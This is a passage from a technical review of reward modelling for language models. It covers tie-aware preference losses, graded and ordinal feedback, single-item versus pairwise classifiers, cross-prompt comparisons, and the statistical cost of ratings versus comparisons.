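$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(s - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - \sigma(s-\alpha) - \sigma(-s-\alpha).$$

This is ordinal regression with three grades and symmetric thresholds, as *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) notes. Merging the "slightly" and "much" grades in the example gives $\alpha = 0.5$. The first answer then has a 62.2% chance of winning, a 19.5% chance of tying and an 18.2% chance of losing. The training loss for a win rises from 0.313 to 0.474 because the threshold is now subtracted from the score gap. A tie pulls the scores together almost twice as strongly as when it counts as half a win for each answer.

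If people judge as Rao and Kupper assumed, both ways of avoiding ties distort the plain classifier's scores. In the example, the true gap is 1.0. Discarding the ties leaves 62.2 wins for every 18.2 losses, and the classifier learns a gap of 1.23. If people have to choose and pick at random when they see no difference, it learns 0.94. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, derived the general formula for forced choices. With $\theta = e^\alpha$, the learned gap is

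$$\hat s = s + \ln \frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-s}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-s}}.$$

The estimated gap is always smaller than the true gap, by at most $\ln\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$, but it has the right sign. For $\theta = 5$, a true gap of 1.0 is estimated as 0.58.

Davidson's 1970 model makes ties more likely when the scores are close, but keeps the odds of winning versus losing the same as in the Bradley-Terry model. If people judge this way, discarding ties wastes data but introduces no bias.

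The experiments on ties give only indirect evidence, because none used ties that people had marked. Chen and colleagues worked with DPO, which needs no separate reward model. For translation, they created "tied" pairs from the two outputs whose automatic quality scores were closest. Adding these pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better output as the winner, made the trained models worse. Adding them as ties with the Rao-Kupper or Davidson formula did not make the models worse, and the models stayed closer to their starting point.

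Liu, Ge and Zhu used their formula to correct a data set of forced choices. With $\theta = 5$, a language model of 2.8 billion parameters trained with the correction beat the same model trained without it in 55.8% of decided cases with Llama as the judge and 53.7% with Qwen. But $\theta = 5$ is an odd value for this data. It implies that people would call a tie 19% of the time even at a reward gap of 3, whereas the two language models that labelled ties in the data found them in about 2% of pairs or fewer. The correction may have helped for some reason other than accounting for ties, such as acting as a margin.

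Tie-aware losses are now used for video. In *Reward Lightning*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) started from a tie-aware loss to train a reward model at Tencent. They found that easy pairs, such as a real video against a generated one, kept pushing the scores further apart and made the model less sensitive to subtle differences. They therefore stopped widening the gap on easy pairs once it passed the average gap on harder ones.

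### Grades as shares of people

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, presented at ICML in 2025, use soft labels but give them a meaning. They code each grade as a number $Z$ between 0 and 1, such as 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for a tie, and use the loss

$$-Z \ln \sigma(s) - (1-Z)\ln \sigma(-s).$$

They assume only that the average grade for a pair equals the share of the population who would prefer the first answer. They call this the "wisdom of the crowd", after a competition to guess an ox's weight, where 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198.

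Suppose 80% of people would prefer the first answer. With two grades, 0 and 1, the assumption requires 80% of judgements to be 1. With an added tie grade of 0.5, 60% of judgements could be 1 and 40% could be 0.5, which also averages 0.8. The loss is linear in $Z$, so with unlimited data both scales lead to the same reward model. With limited data, the finer scale helps because individual labels vary less. The variance is 0.16 with two grades, 0.06 with three, and 0.01 with five evenly spaced grades if judges use only the two nearest to 0.8.

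Liu, Pan and colleagues express this gain in terms of Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. Lower complexity gives a tighter guarantee that performance on the training data will carry over to new data. They prove that graded labels never raise this complexity compared with two-way choices, provided both satisfy the assumption.

They tested this on about 80,000 comparisons, with a 27-billion-parameter reward model as the simulated labeller and five training runs per setting. Accuracy on RewardBench, in percent, was:

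| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two grades | 76.7 | 82.4 |
| Three grades | 80.2 | 85.8 |
| Five grades | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Exact probability | 81.9 | 87.0 |

Most of the improvement came from adding the tie grade, and going from three grades to five added at most one point. In a further test with a fixed number of pairs, making a quarter to three quarters of them ties had no consistent effect on RewardBench accuracy. Models trained only on ties learned nothing useful.

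The program that produced these labels followed the assumption exactly, so the experiment cannot show whether people do. There is good reason to doubt it, because how strongly people prefer an answer is different from how many people prefer it. If two answers are identical except for a typing error in one, nearly everyone will prefer the clean one, but only slightly. The share who prefer it is then close to 1, while the average grade is 0.75. Learned thresholds work better in this case, because a wide band for "slightly better" allows both a large gap and near-certain agreement about the winner.

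Liu, Pan and colleagues object that a tie threshold adds a setting to tune and that a five-grade version would need three such settings. The symmetric ordinal model needs only two for five grades and learns both from the data.

### A distribution over quality levels

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), from February 2026, puts the grades in the reward model's output instead of in the human judgements. People only pick a winner. The model gives each answer a probability for every rating from 1 to 9, which it takes from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the digits. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the probabilities of rating $i$ for the two answers, the chance that the first wins is

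$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} a_i \sum_{j<i} b_j.$$

For example, if the first answer is equally likely to be rated 6 or 8, and the second 5 or 7, the first wins in three of the four combinations, or 75% of the time. When a single score is needed, the model outputs the average rating.

The Bradley-Terry model is a special case of the continuous version of this formula, in which each answer's quality follows a Gumbel distribution with the same fixed spread. If the distribution's shape can vary, it can represent uncertainty about an answer, or have two peaks where annotators disagree. A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss from the same 32-billion-parameter language model scored 1.1 to 2.1 points lower across the benchmarks.

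Training only on which response won still doesn't make a 7 mean "good", because the loss pushes winners towards 9 and losers towards 1 whatever their quality. The researchers therefore added quality labels and trained the model to concentrate its ratings in 7 to 9 for good responses, 4 to 6 for normal ones and 1 to 3 for bad ones. With labels written mostly by AI, the 32-billion-parameter model improved from 66.1% to 67.3% on a benchmark of checkable answers but fell from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench. With careful manual labels for role-playing conversations, a smaller model's overall score rose from 64.3% to 65.4%. A Bradley-Terry model with a margin scored 64.2%, so predicting a distribution without the quality labels brought almost no gain in that test.

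### When "slightly" means different things

All these methods assume that annotators use the grades in the same way. Suppose one annotator's threshold for "much better" is 1 and another's is 3. At a reward gap of 2, the lenient annotator gives that grade 73% of the time and the strict one 27%. If they judge a random mix of pairs, a model with a shared threshold treats most of the difference as noise. But if the strict annotator judges mainly code and the lenient one mainly essays, the reward model will learn gaps that are too small for code and too large for essays.

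Afsharrad and colleagues offer a partial reply. Even when they moved every HelpSteer2 grade up or down by one, the RewardBench average was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. They describe this as a test of annotators who consistently misjudge strength. However, they chose the direction at random for each label, whereas a strict annotator errs in the same direction every time. A shift of one grade also cannot reverse which answer is preferred. Random grades can, and replacing half the labels with them lowered the average to 75.7%.

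Liu, Pan and colleagues propose instructions that define "slightly better" to mean that 75% of the population would prefer the answer. This gives all annotators the same definition, but they have to predict other people's opinions, and the paper does not test whether they can.

An older study in robotics fitted each person's scale separately. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, had people compare two robot movements by setting a slider anywhere from −1 to 1. Their model assumes that the slider position is proportional to the difference in reward until it reaches the end of the scale:

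$$\psi = \frac{R_1 - R_2}{\alpha\,\delta}, \quad \text{cut off at } -1 \text{ and } 1.$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest difference in reward between any two movements, and $\alpha$ is a constant between 0 and 1 that varies from person to person (unrelated to the tie threshold). A person with a small $\alpha$ moves the slider all the way to the end even for modest differences in reward. The program estimates $\alpha$ together with the person's reward function, allowing for normally distributed noise in the slider position.

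In simulated driving, 20 slider answers recovered the true reward weights better than 20 answers of "first", "second" or "about equal". When questions were chosen by the best method, the similarity between learned and true weights, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.77 to 0.86. Wilde and colleagues then ran two studies, with 18 and 14 people, in which a robot served a drink. Ten slider answers predicted a person's later slider answers significantly better than ten three-way choices did. But people were no more satisfied with the robot's final behaviour, and they found the slider slightly harder to use.

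Developers of language models could likewise learn separate thresholds for each annotator if the data recorded who gave each grade. The HelpSteer2 labels would not allow this because they are averaged.

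## Sun and colleagues, 2024: a classifier that scores one answer at a time

Graded comparisons add detail to the Bradley-Terry model, while Sun and colleagues asked how much of the model developers need. Their alternative is a single-item classifier, which predicts whether an answer won its comparison from that answer alone. They released their study in 2024 and presented a shorter version, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, at ICLR (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025).

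### How one comparison per answer can be enough

The Bradley-Terry model is usually used to rank players who meet many times, like the chatbots in Chatbot Arena. Estimating $N$ separate scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons, roughly the number needed to sort $N$ items when every comparison is correct. For 80,000 answers, that is about 1.3 million comparisons, but there are only 40,000 if each answer appears in a single comparison.

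A reward model can work with so few comparisons because it predicts scores from features of the text. In 1973 the statistician Springall wrote the Bradley-Terry score as a weighted sum of features, which for a sports team might be its budget and the age of its players. The data then only have to determine one weight per feature, however many teams there are. In a reward model, the features are an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a language model computes from the prompt and the answer. A neural network replaces the weighted sum.

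Sun and colleagues prove that as the number of comparisons grows, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones and the gaps between learned rewards approach the true gaps. In the limit, the learned reward is therefore correct up to an added constant. The proof assumes that people choose as the Bradley-Terry model describes, that the true reward changes smoothly with the embedding, that the network has a suitable size, and that training comes close to the lowest possible loss. It also assumes that few comparisons have a nearly certain winner. Winning 99.9% of the time implies a reward gap of 6.9 and winning 99.99% a gap of 9.2, but telling those two percentages apart takes a great deal of data.

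The guarantee is too weak to explain why 40,000 comparisons are enough in practice. With 100 features and a reward that has about two well-behaved derivatives, halving the main term of the error bound takes at least 67 million times as many comparisons. Embeddings usually have thousands of features. Real preferences must depend on the embedding in a much simpler way than the theorem allows for.

### Order consistency

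A pair classifier learns how often one answer beats another. Sun and colleagues argue that developers don't need this much information. If the reward model only has to pick the best of several answers, it doesn't matter whether the best answer's score leads by 1 or by 10.

They call the weaker requirement order consistency. A learned reward $\hat r$ satisfies it if, for any two answers with different true rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$,

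$$(\hat r_1 - \hat r_2)(r_1 - r_2) > 0.$$

The learned reward can then be any strictly increasing function of the true one. If three answers have true rewards of 0, 2 and 3, learned rewards of 0, 4 and 9 work just as well for this purpose.

Nobody observes the true rewards, so the reward model learns to agree with people's labels. It can order a pair wrongly only if the label is wrong or the model disagrees with the label, so its error rate is at most the share of labels that are wrong plus the share the model disagrees with. If 5% of labels are wrong and the model disagrees with 5% of all labels, it orders at least 90% of pairs correctly. Sun and colleagues prove a related bound under stricter conditions.

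Such bounds are weak when labels are noisy. If 30% of labels are wrong, a model that orders every pair correctly disagrees with 30% of the labels. The bound adds these two rates, so it guarantees only that the model orders 40% of pairs correctly. A reward model can still do well on such data because random mistakes tend to average out over many similar answers, but the bound doesn't account for this.

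### Deriving the single-item classifier

Order consistency doesn't require the reward model to work with pairs, so the single-item classifier can treat each winner (label 1) and each loser (label 0) as a separate example. Let $f_w$ and $f_l$ be its raw outputs for the winner and the loser, where a positive output predicts "won". The loss for the two answers is

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma(f_w) - \ln \sigma(-f_l).$$

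If the classifier predicts both labels correctly, $f_w$ is positive and $f_l$ is negative, so the winner has the higher score. The pair can be in the wrong order only if at least one prediction is wrong, and

$$P(\text{either label wrong}) \le P(\text{winner's label wrong}) + P(\text{loser's label wrong}).$$

For example, a classifier that gets 10% of winners and 15% of losers wrong must order at least 75% of the pairs correctly.

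Similarly, the single-item training loss is never smaller than the pair classifier's loss for the same two outputs, because $\sigma(f_w)\,\sigma(-f_l)$ is never larger than $\sigma(f_w - f_l)$. For outputs of 2.0 and 1.0, the single-item loss is 1.44 and the pair loss is 0.313. Most of the difference comes from the loser's positive output, which the single-item loss pushes towards negative values even though the winner already scores higher.

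The bound on errors can be much higher than the actual error rate. Suppose the answers to a prompt are spread evenly from worst to best, and people compare random pairs without mistakes. An answer that is better than 60% of the others then wins 60% of the time. The most accurate classifier predicts a win for every answer in the upper half, and it is wrong about a quarter of winners and a quarter of losers. With these error rates, the bound guarantees the correct order for only half the pairs. But the classifier's raw output rises with the chance of winning, so ranking answers by that output puts every pair in the right order.

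This suggests a better justification for the method. If every answer is compared with answers from the same pool, a better answer is more likely to win, and a classifier that estimates this probability well will rank answers correctly. In the usual data, however, an answer is compared only with other answers to the same prompt, so the pool changes with the prompt.

Suppose one prompt has answers worth 3 and 2, and another has answers worth 1 and 0. The answer worth 2 counts as a loser and the answer worth 1 as a winner. The last column shows the best fit for a simple classifier whose output is a constant plus a multiple of the true worth.

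| Answer | True worth | Label | Fitted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt, better answer | 3 | 1 | 1.36 |
| First prompt, worse answer | 2 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Second prompt, better answer | 1 | 1 | −0.45 |
| Second prompt, worse answer | 0 | 0 | −1.36 |

The fitted outputs still have the right order, but the contradictory labels weaken the effect of worth on the output. Each extra unit of worth adds 0.91. If the prompts differed more, with answers worth 13 and 12 for one and 3 and 2 for the other, each unit would add only 0.04, and other features of the text could easily outweigh that effect. A pair classifier avoids this problem because the difference in worth within each pair is 1 in both cases.

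A network that also uses features of the prompt can learn how good the answers to each kind of prompt usually are, and score each answer relative to that level. These scores work for choosing between answers to the same prompt. They are unsuitable for comparing answers to different prompts, because the network may score the answer worth 1 above the answer worth 2.

### More than 12,000 runs

Sun and colleagues tested both kinds of classifier with answers from six language models: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without further training on demonstrations written by GPT-4. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data sets, which each have about 42,000 training prompts and about 2,300 test prompts. The language models wrote ten answers to each training prompt and 500 to each test prompt.

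The reward models were small. Gemma 2B turned every prompt and answer into an embedding, and the reward model learned only from these numbers. The pair classifier was a three-layer network. The single-item classifier was either the same kind of network or a set of decision trees built with LightGBM, a standard software library. The method has the practical advantage of working with any ordinary classifier, such as these trees. Because the embeddings were computed in advance, each run took less than half an hour on one processor core, which made it feasible to do more than 12,000 runs.

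A simulated labeller made all the comparisons, using the scores of an existing reward model as the true rewards. It chose the better of two answers with probability $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the size of the gap in true reward and $\beta$ sets the labeller's reliability. Raising $\beta$ from 0.5 to 10 lowered the error rate from 38% to 5%. The number of comparisons ranged from 5,000 to 40,000. Each trained reward model then picked the best of the 500 answers to each test prompt, and the researchers measured how much the true reward improved.

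The single-item classifiers did better overall. Their performance fell less as the share of wrong labels rose, and it improved more consistently as the number of labels grew. The pair classifier did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. In their plain-language summary, Sun, Shen and Ton more modestly call the single-item classifier "comparable" to the pair classifier in most experiments.

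Surprisingly, the pair classifier did worse on noisy labels, even though the simulated labeller made mistakes in exactly the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The single-item loss ties all scores to a fixed zero, which may leave the network less freedom to fit wrong labels, but the experiments don't isolate the cause. The researchers also used one default configuration instead of tuning each method, so part of the difference could come from settings that suited one method better. The result may not carry over from small networks on fixed embeddings to whole language models, which developers usually train along with the scoring layer.

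Real annotators also make mistakes that no simulated labeller in this study made. They may consistently favour long answers or overlook a factual error, and more labels would not average out such mistakes for either classifier.

### Where the right order is not enough

The claim that order is sufficient holds for best-of-N selection. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model is always optimal for this use if it ranks every pair correctly. In their published version, Sun and colleagues limit the claim to methods that select among sampled answers and to contextual bandits, problems in which an agent makes one choice and receives its reward immediately.

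When rewards add up over several steps, their sizes matter as well as their order. In the following example, the learned reward is the square of the true one, so it ranks individual steps correctly.

| Plan | True rewards | True sum | Learned rewards | Learned sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2, then 2 | 4 | 4, then 4 | 8 |
| Uneven | 3, then 0 | 3 | 9, then 0 | 9 |

The steady plan is better, but a policy trained on the learned reward would choose the uneven one. Uncertain outcomes cause the same problem, as in Knox and colleagues' gamble example. Here, squaring the rewards would rank an even chance of 3 or 0 above a certain 2.

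Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a general test for such cases in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. When several reward functions fit the same data, the ambiguity is harmless if they all lead to the same result in the intended use. Otherwise, the data are not enough to determine the result. By this test, a ranking of single steps is enough for picking the best step but not for planning.

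A language model's answer usually counts as one step, so it might seem that order would be enough there. But reinforcement learning normally includes a penalty that keeps the policy close to the model it started from. With a penalty of strength $\gamma$, the best policy gives an answer $y$ a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\gamma},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability for that answer. Changing the sizes of the rewards therefore changes the policy, even if their order stays the same.

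Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, illustrate this with two excellent answers. People prefer the first to a reference answer 99% of the time and the second 99.9% of the time. With $\gamma = 1$, training on the ordinary Bradley-Terry rewards multiplies the odds of the second answer over the first by 10, although a person would hardly notice the difference between them. Training on the logarithm of the winning probability instead multiplies those odds by only 1.01, even though both rewards rank the answers the same way.

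In their experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, policies trained on the second kind of reward improved more for the same distance from the starting model. The change did not affect the ranking of answers to each prompt, so the improvement must have come from the sizes of the rewards. Based on their analysis, they also recommend using the logarithm of the predicted probability instead of the raw output when a classifier is trained on labels for whether a single answer is good. Sun and colleagues' labels record whether an answer won, not whether it was good, so the recommendation would apply to their classifier only if the developer defines a good answer as one that wins.

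The size of the differences between scores also affects how quickly a policy learns. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely when its score is above the policy's average. If the answers the policy is likely to give all have nearly the same score, the policy changes slowly. Razin and colleagues prove that training can be arbitrarily slow even with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly.

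They tested this on Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, using the reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. They compressed the true reward so that it separated answers less but kept their order, then compared it with five ordinary reward models after putting all the rewards on the same scale. The ordinary models ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly, but the variance of their scores for those answers was three to six times that of the compressed reward. Over six passes through the training prompts, the compressed reward improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate models did. Accuracy still matters in longer training, because progress with an inaccurate reward model stops sooner and can reverse.

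A language model has limited capacity, so a change that improves its answer to one prompt can make its answer to another worse. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare a model that corrects a dangerous medical error, worth 100, with one that improves the style of two other answers, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins on two prompts out of three, but the first is far better overall. They prove that no training method can always find the best model from plain comparisons of answers to the same prompt.

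They propose asking annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. They collected over 25,000 such judgements, and the annotators reported that naming a price took only 6% to 10% longer than choosing a winner. A model trained on the prices predicted held-out prices with 56% less squared error than one trained on plain choices. This is a modest test, because only the first model had learned from prices, but it shows that the prices contained information about how strongly annotators preferred an answer that the choices lacked.

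### Comparing answers to different prompts

The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't require the two answers in a comparison to share a prompt, so Sun and colleagues also tried comparing answers to different prompts. They give the analogy of young footballers who play only within their own cities. Local matches rank the players in each city but can't show how players from different cities compare. Comparisons across prompts would show how answers to different prompts compare, by determining the separate constant for each prompt that same-prompt comparisons leave undetermined.

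They might also produce more accurate labels. The simulated labeller is more often right when the gap in reward is large, and two answers from the same model to the same prompt tend to be similar. Suppose the reward gaps, multiplied by $\beta$, follow a normal distribution around zero. The share of correct labels then depends on the variance of that distribution:

| Variance of the gap | Correct labels |
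|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% |
| 2 | 72.5% |
| 4 | 77.8% |
| 10 | 84.3% |

Sun and colleagues published these percentages for the variance of each answer's reward, but the percentages match the variance of the gap. If the average reward varies between prompts as much as rewards vary within a prompt, comparing across prompts doubles the variance of the gap. Accuracy would then rise from 67.5% to 72.5%, for example. Sun and colleagues prove that comparing across prompts never lowers the expected accuracy if the rewards for each prompt follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution and the labeller's accuracy rises with the gap at a diminishing rate.

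More accurate labels are not always more useful. Comparing good answers with gibberish would produce almost perfect labels, but they would teach the reward model little about choosing between two good answers. Similarly, if two answers to different prompts differ in quality mainly because one prompt is easier, a correct label gives more information about the prompts than about the answers. Comparing across prompts helps most when the same features make answers good for every prompt, because those features vary more among answers to different prompts than among answers to the same prompt.

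In experiments with 40,000 comparisons and $\beta = 1$, reward models trained on comparisons across prompts picked better answers than those trained on same-prompt comparisons, on both data sets and with all three kinds of reward model. The size of the advantage depended on how different the two answers to each prompt were. When the researchers used the two middle-ranked answers out of ten, same-prompt comparisons often failed to produce a useful reward model, and comparing across prompts helped a lot. When they used the best and worst of the ten, the advantage shrank, but comparing across prompts did no obvious harm.

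Sun and colleagues conclude that ordinary data probably has too little variety, because the average gap between two randomly chosen answers was close to the gap between the middle-ranked ones. That result is odd. If rewards followed a normal distribution, the average gap would be 1.13 standard deviations for two random answers, 0.25 for the middle two of ten, and 3.08 for the best and worst. Random pairs should therefore offer much more variety than the artificial pairs of similar answers.

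The simulated labeller could easily compare answers to different prompts because it already had a score for every answer. If those scores came from a reward model trained on same-prompt comparisons, as is usual, human judgements had not determined how scores for different prompts relate. Some of the labels that counted as correct may have reflected only that model's arbitrary constants for each prompt.

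People would find the task much harder. Suppose one answer explains a tax rule correctly and another is a mediocre wedding toast. An annotator could ask which answer responds better to its own prompt, which matters more to the user, or which was harder to write, and these questions can lead to different choices. It is equally unclear how a polite refusal of a dangerous request compares with a good recipe. Annotators would also have to read two prompts instead of one, and might need to know about two subjects. Clear instructions could settle which question to ask, but nobody in this study tested whether people would then agree.

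*Reviving The Classics* (2025) states that such comparisons assume people judge all answers by one reward that has the same meaning for every prompt. This is plausible if two prompts differ by a word that doesn't change their meaning, but less so if they are unrelated, since what makes an answer to one prompt good may have little to do with what makes an answer to the other good.

Developers can also get scores that are comparable across prompts without asking people to compare answers to different prompts. *WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model that learns from users' reactions in real conversations, using ordinal regression on a single scale for all prompts. The researchers tested how often an answer that a user liked scored higher than one that a user disliked, whether or not the two answered the same prompt. They report that the model's scores were more consistent across prompts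 than those of conventional reward models, and they attribute this to the common scale. Such scores would suit a single rejection threshold for all prompts.

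## How many judgements each format needs

Most studies of reward models report how many questions people answered. That number alone can make a format look like less or more work than it is, because a question may show one item or two, and some questions take longer to answer.

### Queries, items and time

Let $Q$ be the number of queries, $k$ the number of items that each query shows, and $t$ the average time per answer. The number of items viewed, $V$, and the human time, $T$, are then

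$$V = kQ, \qquad T = tQ = \frac{t}{k}\,V.$$

A rating has $k = 1$ and a comparison has $k = 2$. At the speeds White and colleagues measured, 4.3 seconds per rating and 6.9 per comparison, 1,000 comparisons mean 2,000 viewings and 115 minutes of work. The number of ratings that costs the same depends on which cost is held equal:

| Cost held equal | Ratings | Human time for the ratings |
|---|---|---|
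| Queries | 1,000 | 72 minutes |
| Human time | About 1,600 | 115 minutes |
| Items viewed | 2,000 | 143 minutes |

Kharyal and colleagues gave each method the same number of queries when they tested R4, so the comparison methods got more human time. The number of viewings can also exceed the number of different items. LiRE's 49 comparisons for a list of 16 clips involve 98 viewings, and the person sees most clips several times.

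### When comparing beats scoring

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Shah, Parekh and colleagues measured errors and time in seven tasks, each with 100 workers on Mechanical Turk. Some workers entered a number for every item. The others saw the same items in pairs and picked the one with the larger number. The researchers then converted the numbers into choices, counting a tie as half an error.

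| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Frequencies of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
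| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Search results and taglines have no correct answers, so for those two tasks the "errors" are disagreements between workers.

In every task, people made fewer errors when comparing items than when scoring them. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare two items by scoring each one in their heads, because comparing would then be unlikely to produce fewer errors.

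The times are harder to interpret because they are medians for a whole task, and pairing the items reduces the number of answers. If each item appeared in one pair, a single comparison took about as long as a single score in four of the tasks, longer for taglines, and a little over half as long for distances and spelling. Much of the time saved therefore came from asking fewer questions. This is consistent with White and colleagues' finding that a comparison takes longer than a rating, since choosing between two classes is quicker than estimating a number.

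A score also contains more information than a choice, so fewer errors per answer do not settle which format is better. Shah and colleagues analysed $n$ answers spread evenly over $d$ items. They assumed that a score equals the item's true quality plus independent normal noise with variance $\sigma_c^2$. Each item then gets $n/d$ scores, and their average has an expected squared error of

$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}.$$

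For comparisons, Shah and colleagues used Thurstone's model, with noise of variance $\sigma_o^2$ on the difference between two items. They proved that the error is again proportional to $d\sigma_o^2/n$, with a factor that depends only on how widely the qualities vary relative to the noise. Collecting more answers or adding more items therefore doesn't change which format is better. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reaches the same conclusion. Shah and colleagues advise developers to measure the noise in both formats on a few items with known answers before choosing one.

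However, their limits on the factor are too far apart to give a threshold. If no quality is more than half of $\sigma_o$ from the average, the upper limit is about 2.6 million times the lower one. For many items of nearly equal quality, a standard large-sample calculation gives a more useful figure:

$$\text{error from comparisons} \approx \frac{\pi}{4}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}.$$

By this estimate, $n$ comparisons are better than $n$ scores if $\sigma_o^2$ is below $1.27\,\sigma_c^2$. If a comparison were as noisy as the difference between two independent scores, $\sigma_o^2$ would be $2\sigma_c^2$, and matching the scores would take 57% more comparisons. At White and colleagues' speeds, comparisons are better for the same human time only if $\sigma_o^2$ is below $0.79\,\sigma_c^2$, so a comparison must be less noisy than a single score. This is possible when a judge's leniency affects both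 items equally and cancels out.

Shah and colleagues also estimated the true values in three tasks from the answers of five randomly chosen workers per format, repeating the draw 100 times. For distances, the average squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For spelling mistakes, where the two formats had similar error rates, it was 0.358 with comparisons and 0.350 with scores. Comparisons gave a better ranking in all three tasks.

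The error also depends on which pairs people compare. If they compare items within two separate halves of a collection and only one pair links the halves, the bound on the total squared error grows as $d^3/n$, compared with $d^2/n$ for well-spread pairs. Ordinary data for language models are a more extreme case, because no comparison links the answers to different prompts.

### Raters with unknown thresholds

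Shah and colleagues' model treats errors in scores as random noise that averages out. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) instead assumes that raters make no errors and agree on the order of the items, but have different standards. Each rater gives a thumbs-up to every item above a personal threshold. A program chooses which items to show the raters without knowing their thresholds.

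Suppose four items are worth 0.20, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.90. A rater with a threshold of 0.40 separates the first item from the other three. Separating the middle two requires a rater whose threshold lies between 0.50 and 0.55. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, only one rater in 20 qualifies, and the program has to collect ratings to identify which one. Any rater could compare the two items directly.

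Villemaud and colleagues measure the remaining uncertainty by $F$, the largest total difference in rank between two orders that both fit the ratings. If only one pair of neighbours is in doubt, $F$ is 2. With $n$ items and $m$ raters, where $m$ grows faster than $n$, the expected value is approximately

$$F \approx \frac{2n^2}{m}\,D, \qquad D = \int_0^1 \frac{f_X(y)^2}{f_Y(y)}\,dy.$$

Here $f_X$ is the density of the items' scores and $f_Y$ the density of the thresholds. $D$ is 1 if the two densities are the same and larger otherwise.

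For 100 items and $D = 1$, reducing $F$ to 2 takes about 10,000 raters, each giving at least one rating. Binary insertion, the procedure LiRE uses, would put the same items in perfect order with at most 573 comparisons if every comparison is correct. With ratings, the expected number of raters needed for a perfect order is infinite, because some pairs of items may be arbitrarily close together.

A rough order needs far fewer ratings than an exact one. Villemaud and colleagues' formula for equal numbers of raters and items implies that 100 raters would leave each of 100 items uncertain by one or two places on average. The number of ratings needed for a rough order grows as $n \log n$, as it does for comparisons.

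A fine ranking needs so many raters because each rater is assumed to have a fixed, unknown threshold and only two classes to choose from. A scale with five classes has four thresholds, which reduces the number of raters from 10,000 to about 2,500. A mismatch between items and thresholds increases the number needed. If all the items are in the top tenth of the scale and the thresholds are spread evenly across the whole scale, $D$ is about 10. A similar mismatch could occur late in training, when nearly all behaviour is good.

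A reward model rarely needs so fine a ranking, because confusing two nearly identical clips does little harm.

### What scores add to a ranking

Keeping only the order of each person's scores is one way to handle raters who use a scale differently, but it throws away useful information. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, proved that this is true however badly calibrated the raters are.

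In the simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. Each reviewer would give a better item a higher score, but their scales can be completely different. Neither reviewer has compared the items, so their rankings can't be used to tell which is better. Choosing the item with the higher score can also be wrong half the time, for instance if one reviewer always gives higher scores than the other.

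Wang and Shah's rule chooses the higher-scored item with a probability that increases with the gap between the scores $y_1$ and $y_2$:

$$P = \frac{1 + w}{2}, \qquad w = \frac{|y_1-y_2|}{1+|y_1-y_2|}.$$

Suppose the items are worth 0.8 and 0.3, the first reviewer reports the true value, and the second adds 1. The rule gives the following results:

| Assignment | Score of better item | Score of worse item | Gap | Chance of choosing correctly |
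|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient reviewer has the worse item | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 33.3% |
| Lenient reviewer has the better item | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 80.0% |

The two assignments are equally likely, so the rule is right 56.7% of the time. It works because the gap is larger when the lenient reviewer has the better item. Wang and Shah proved that the rule beats guessing for any two items and any two increasing scales, and that no deterministic rule can. They also extended it to rankings of many items.

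The gain is small, though. In a simulation with one reviewer who added 1 to every score, the best version of the rule lowered the error rate from 50% to about 45.5%. With perfectly calibrated reviewers, the rule was wrong about 37.5% of the time, whereas choosing the higher score would never have been wrong.

The proof depends on random assignment and on scores that agree with the reviewer's own ranking. Wang and Shah had careful work such as peer review in mind, and they note that quick crowdsourced scores may not meet the second condition. Their result is for continuous scales, so it doesn't contradict Villemaud and colleagues' analysis of coarse ratings.

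### How PEBBLE and SURF saved comparisons

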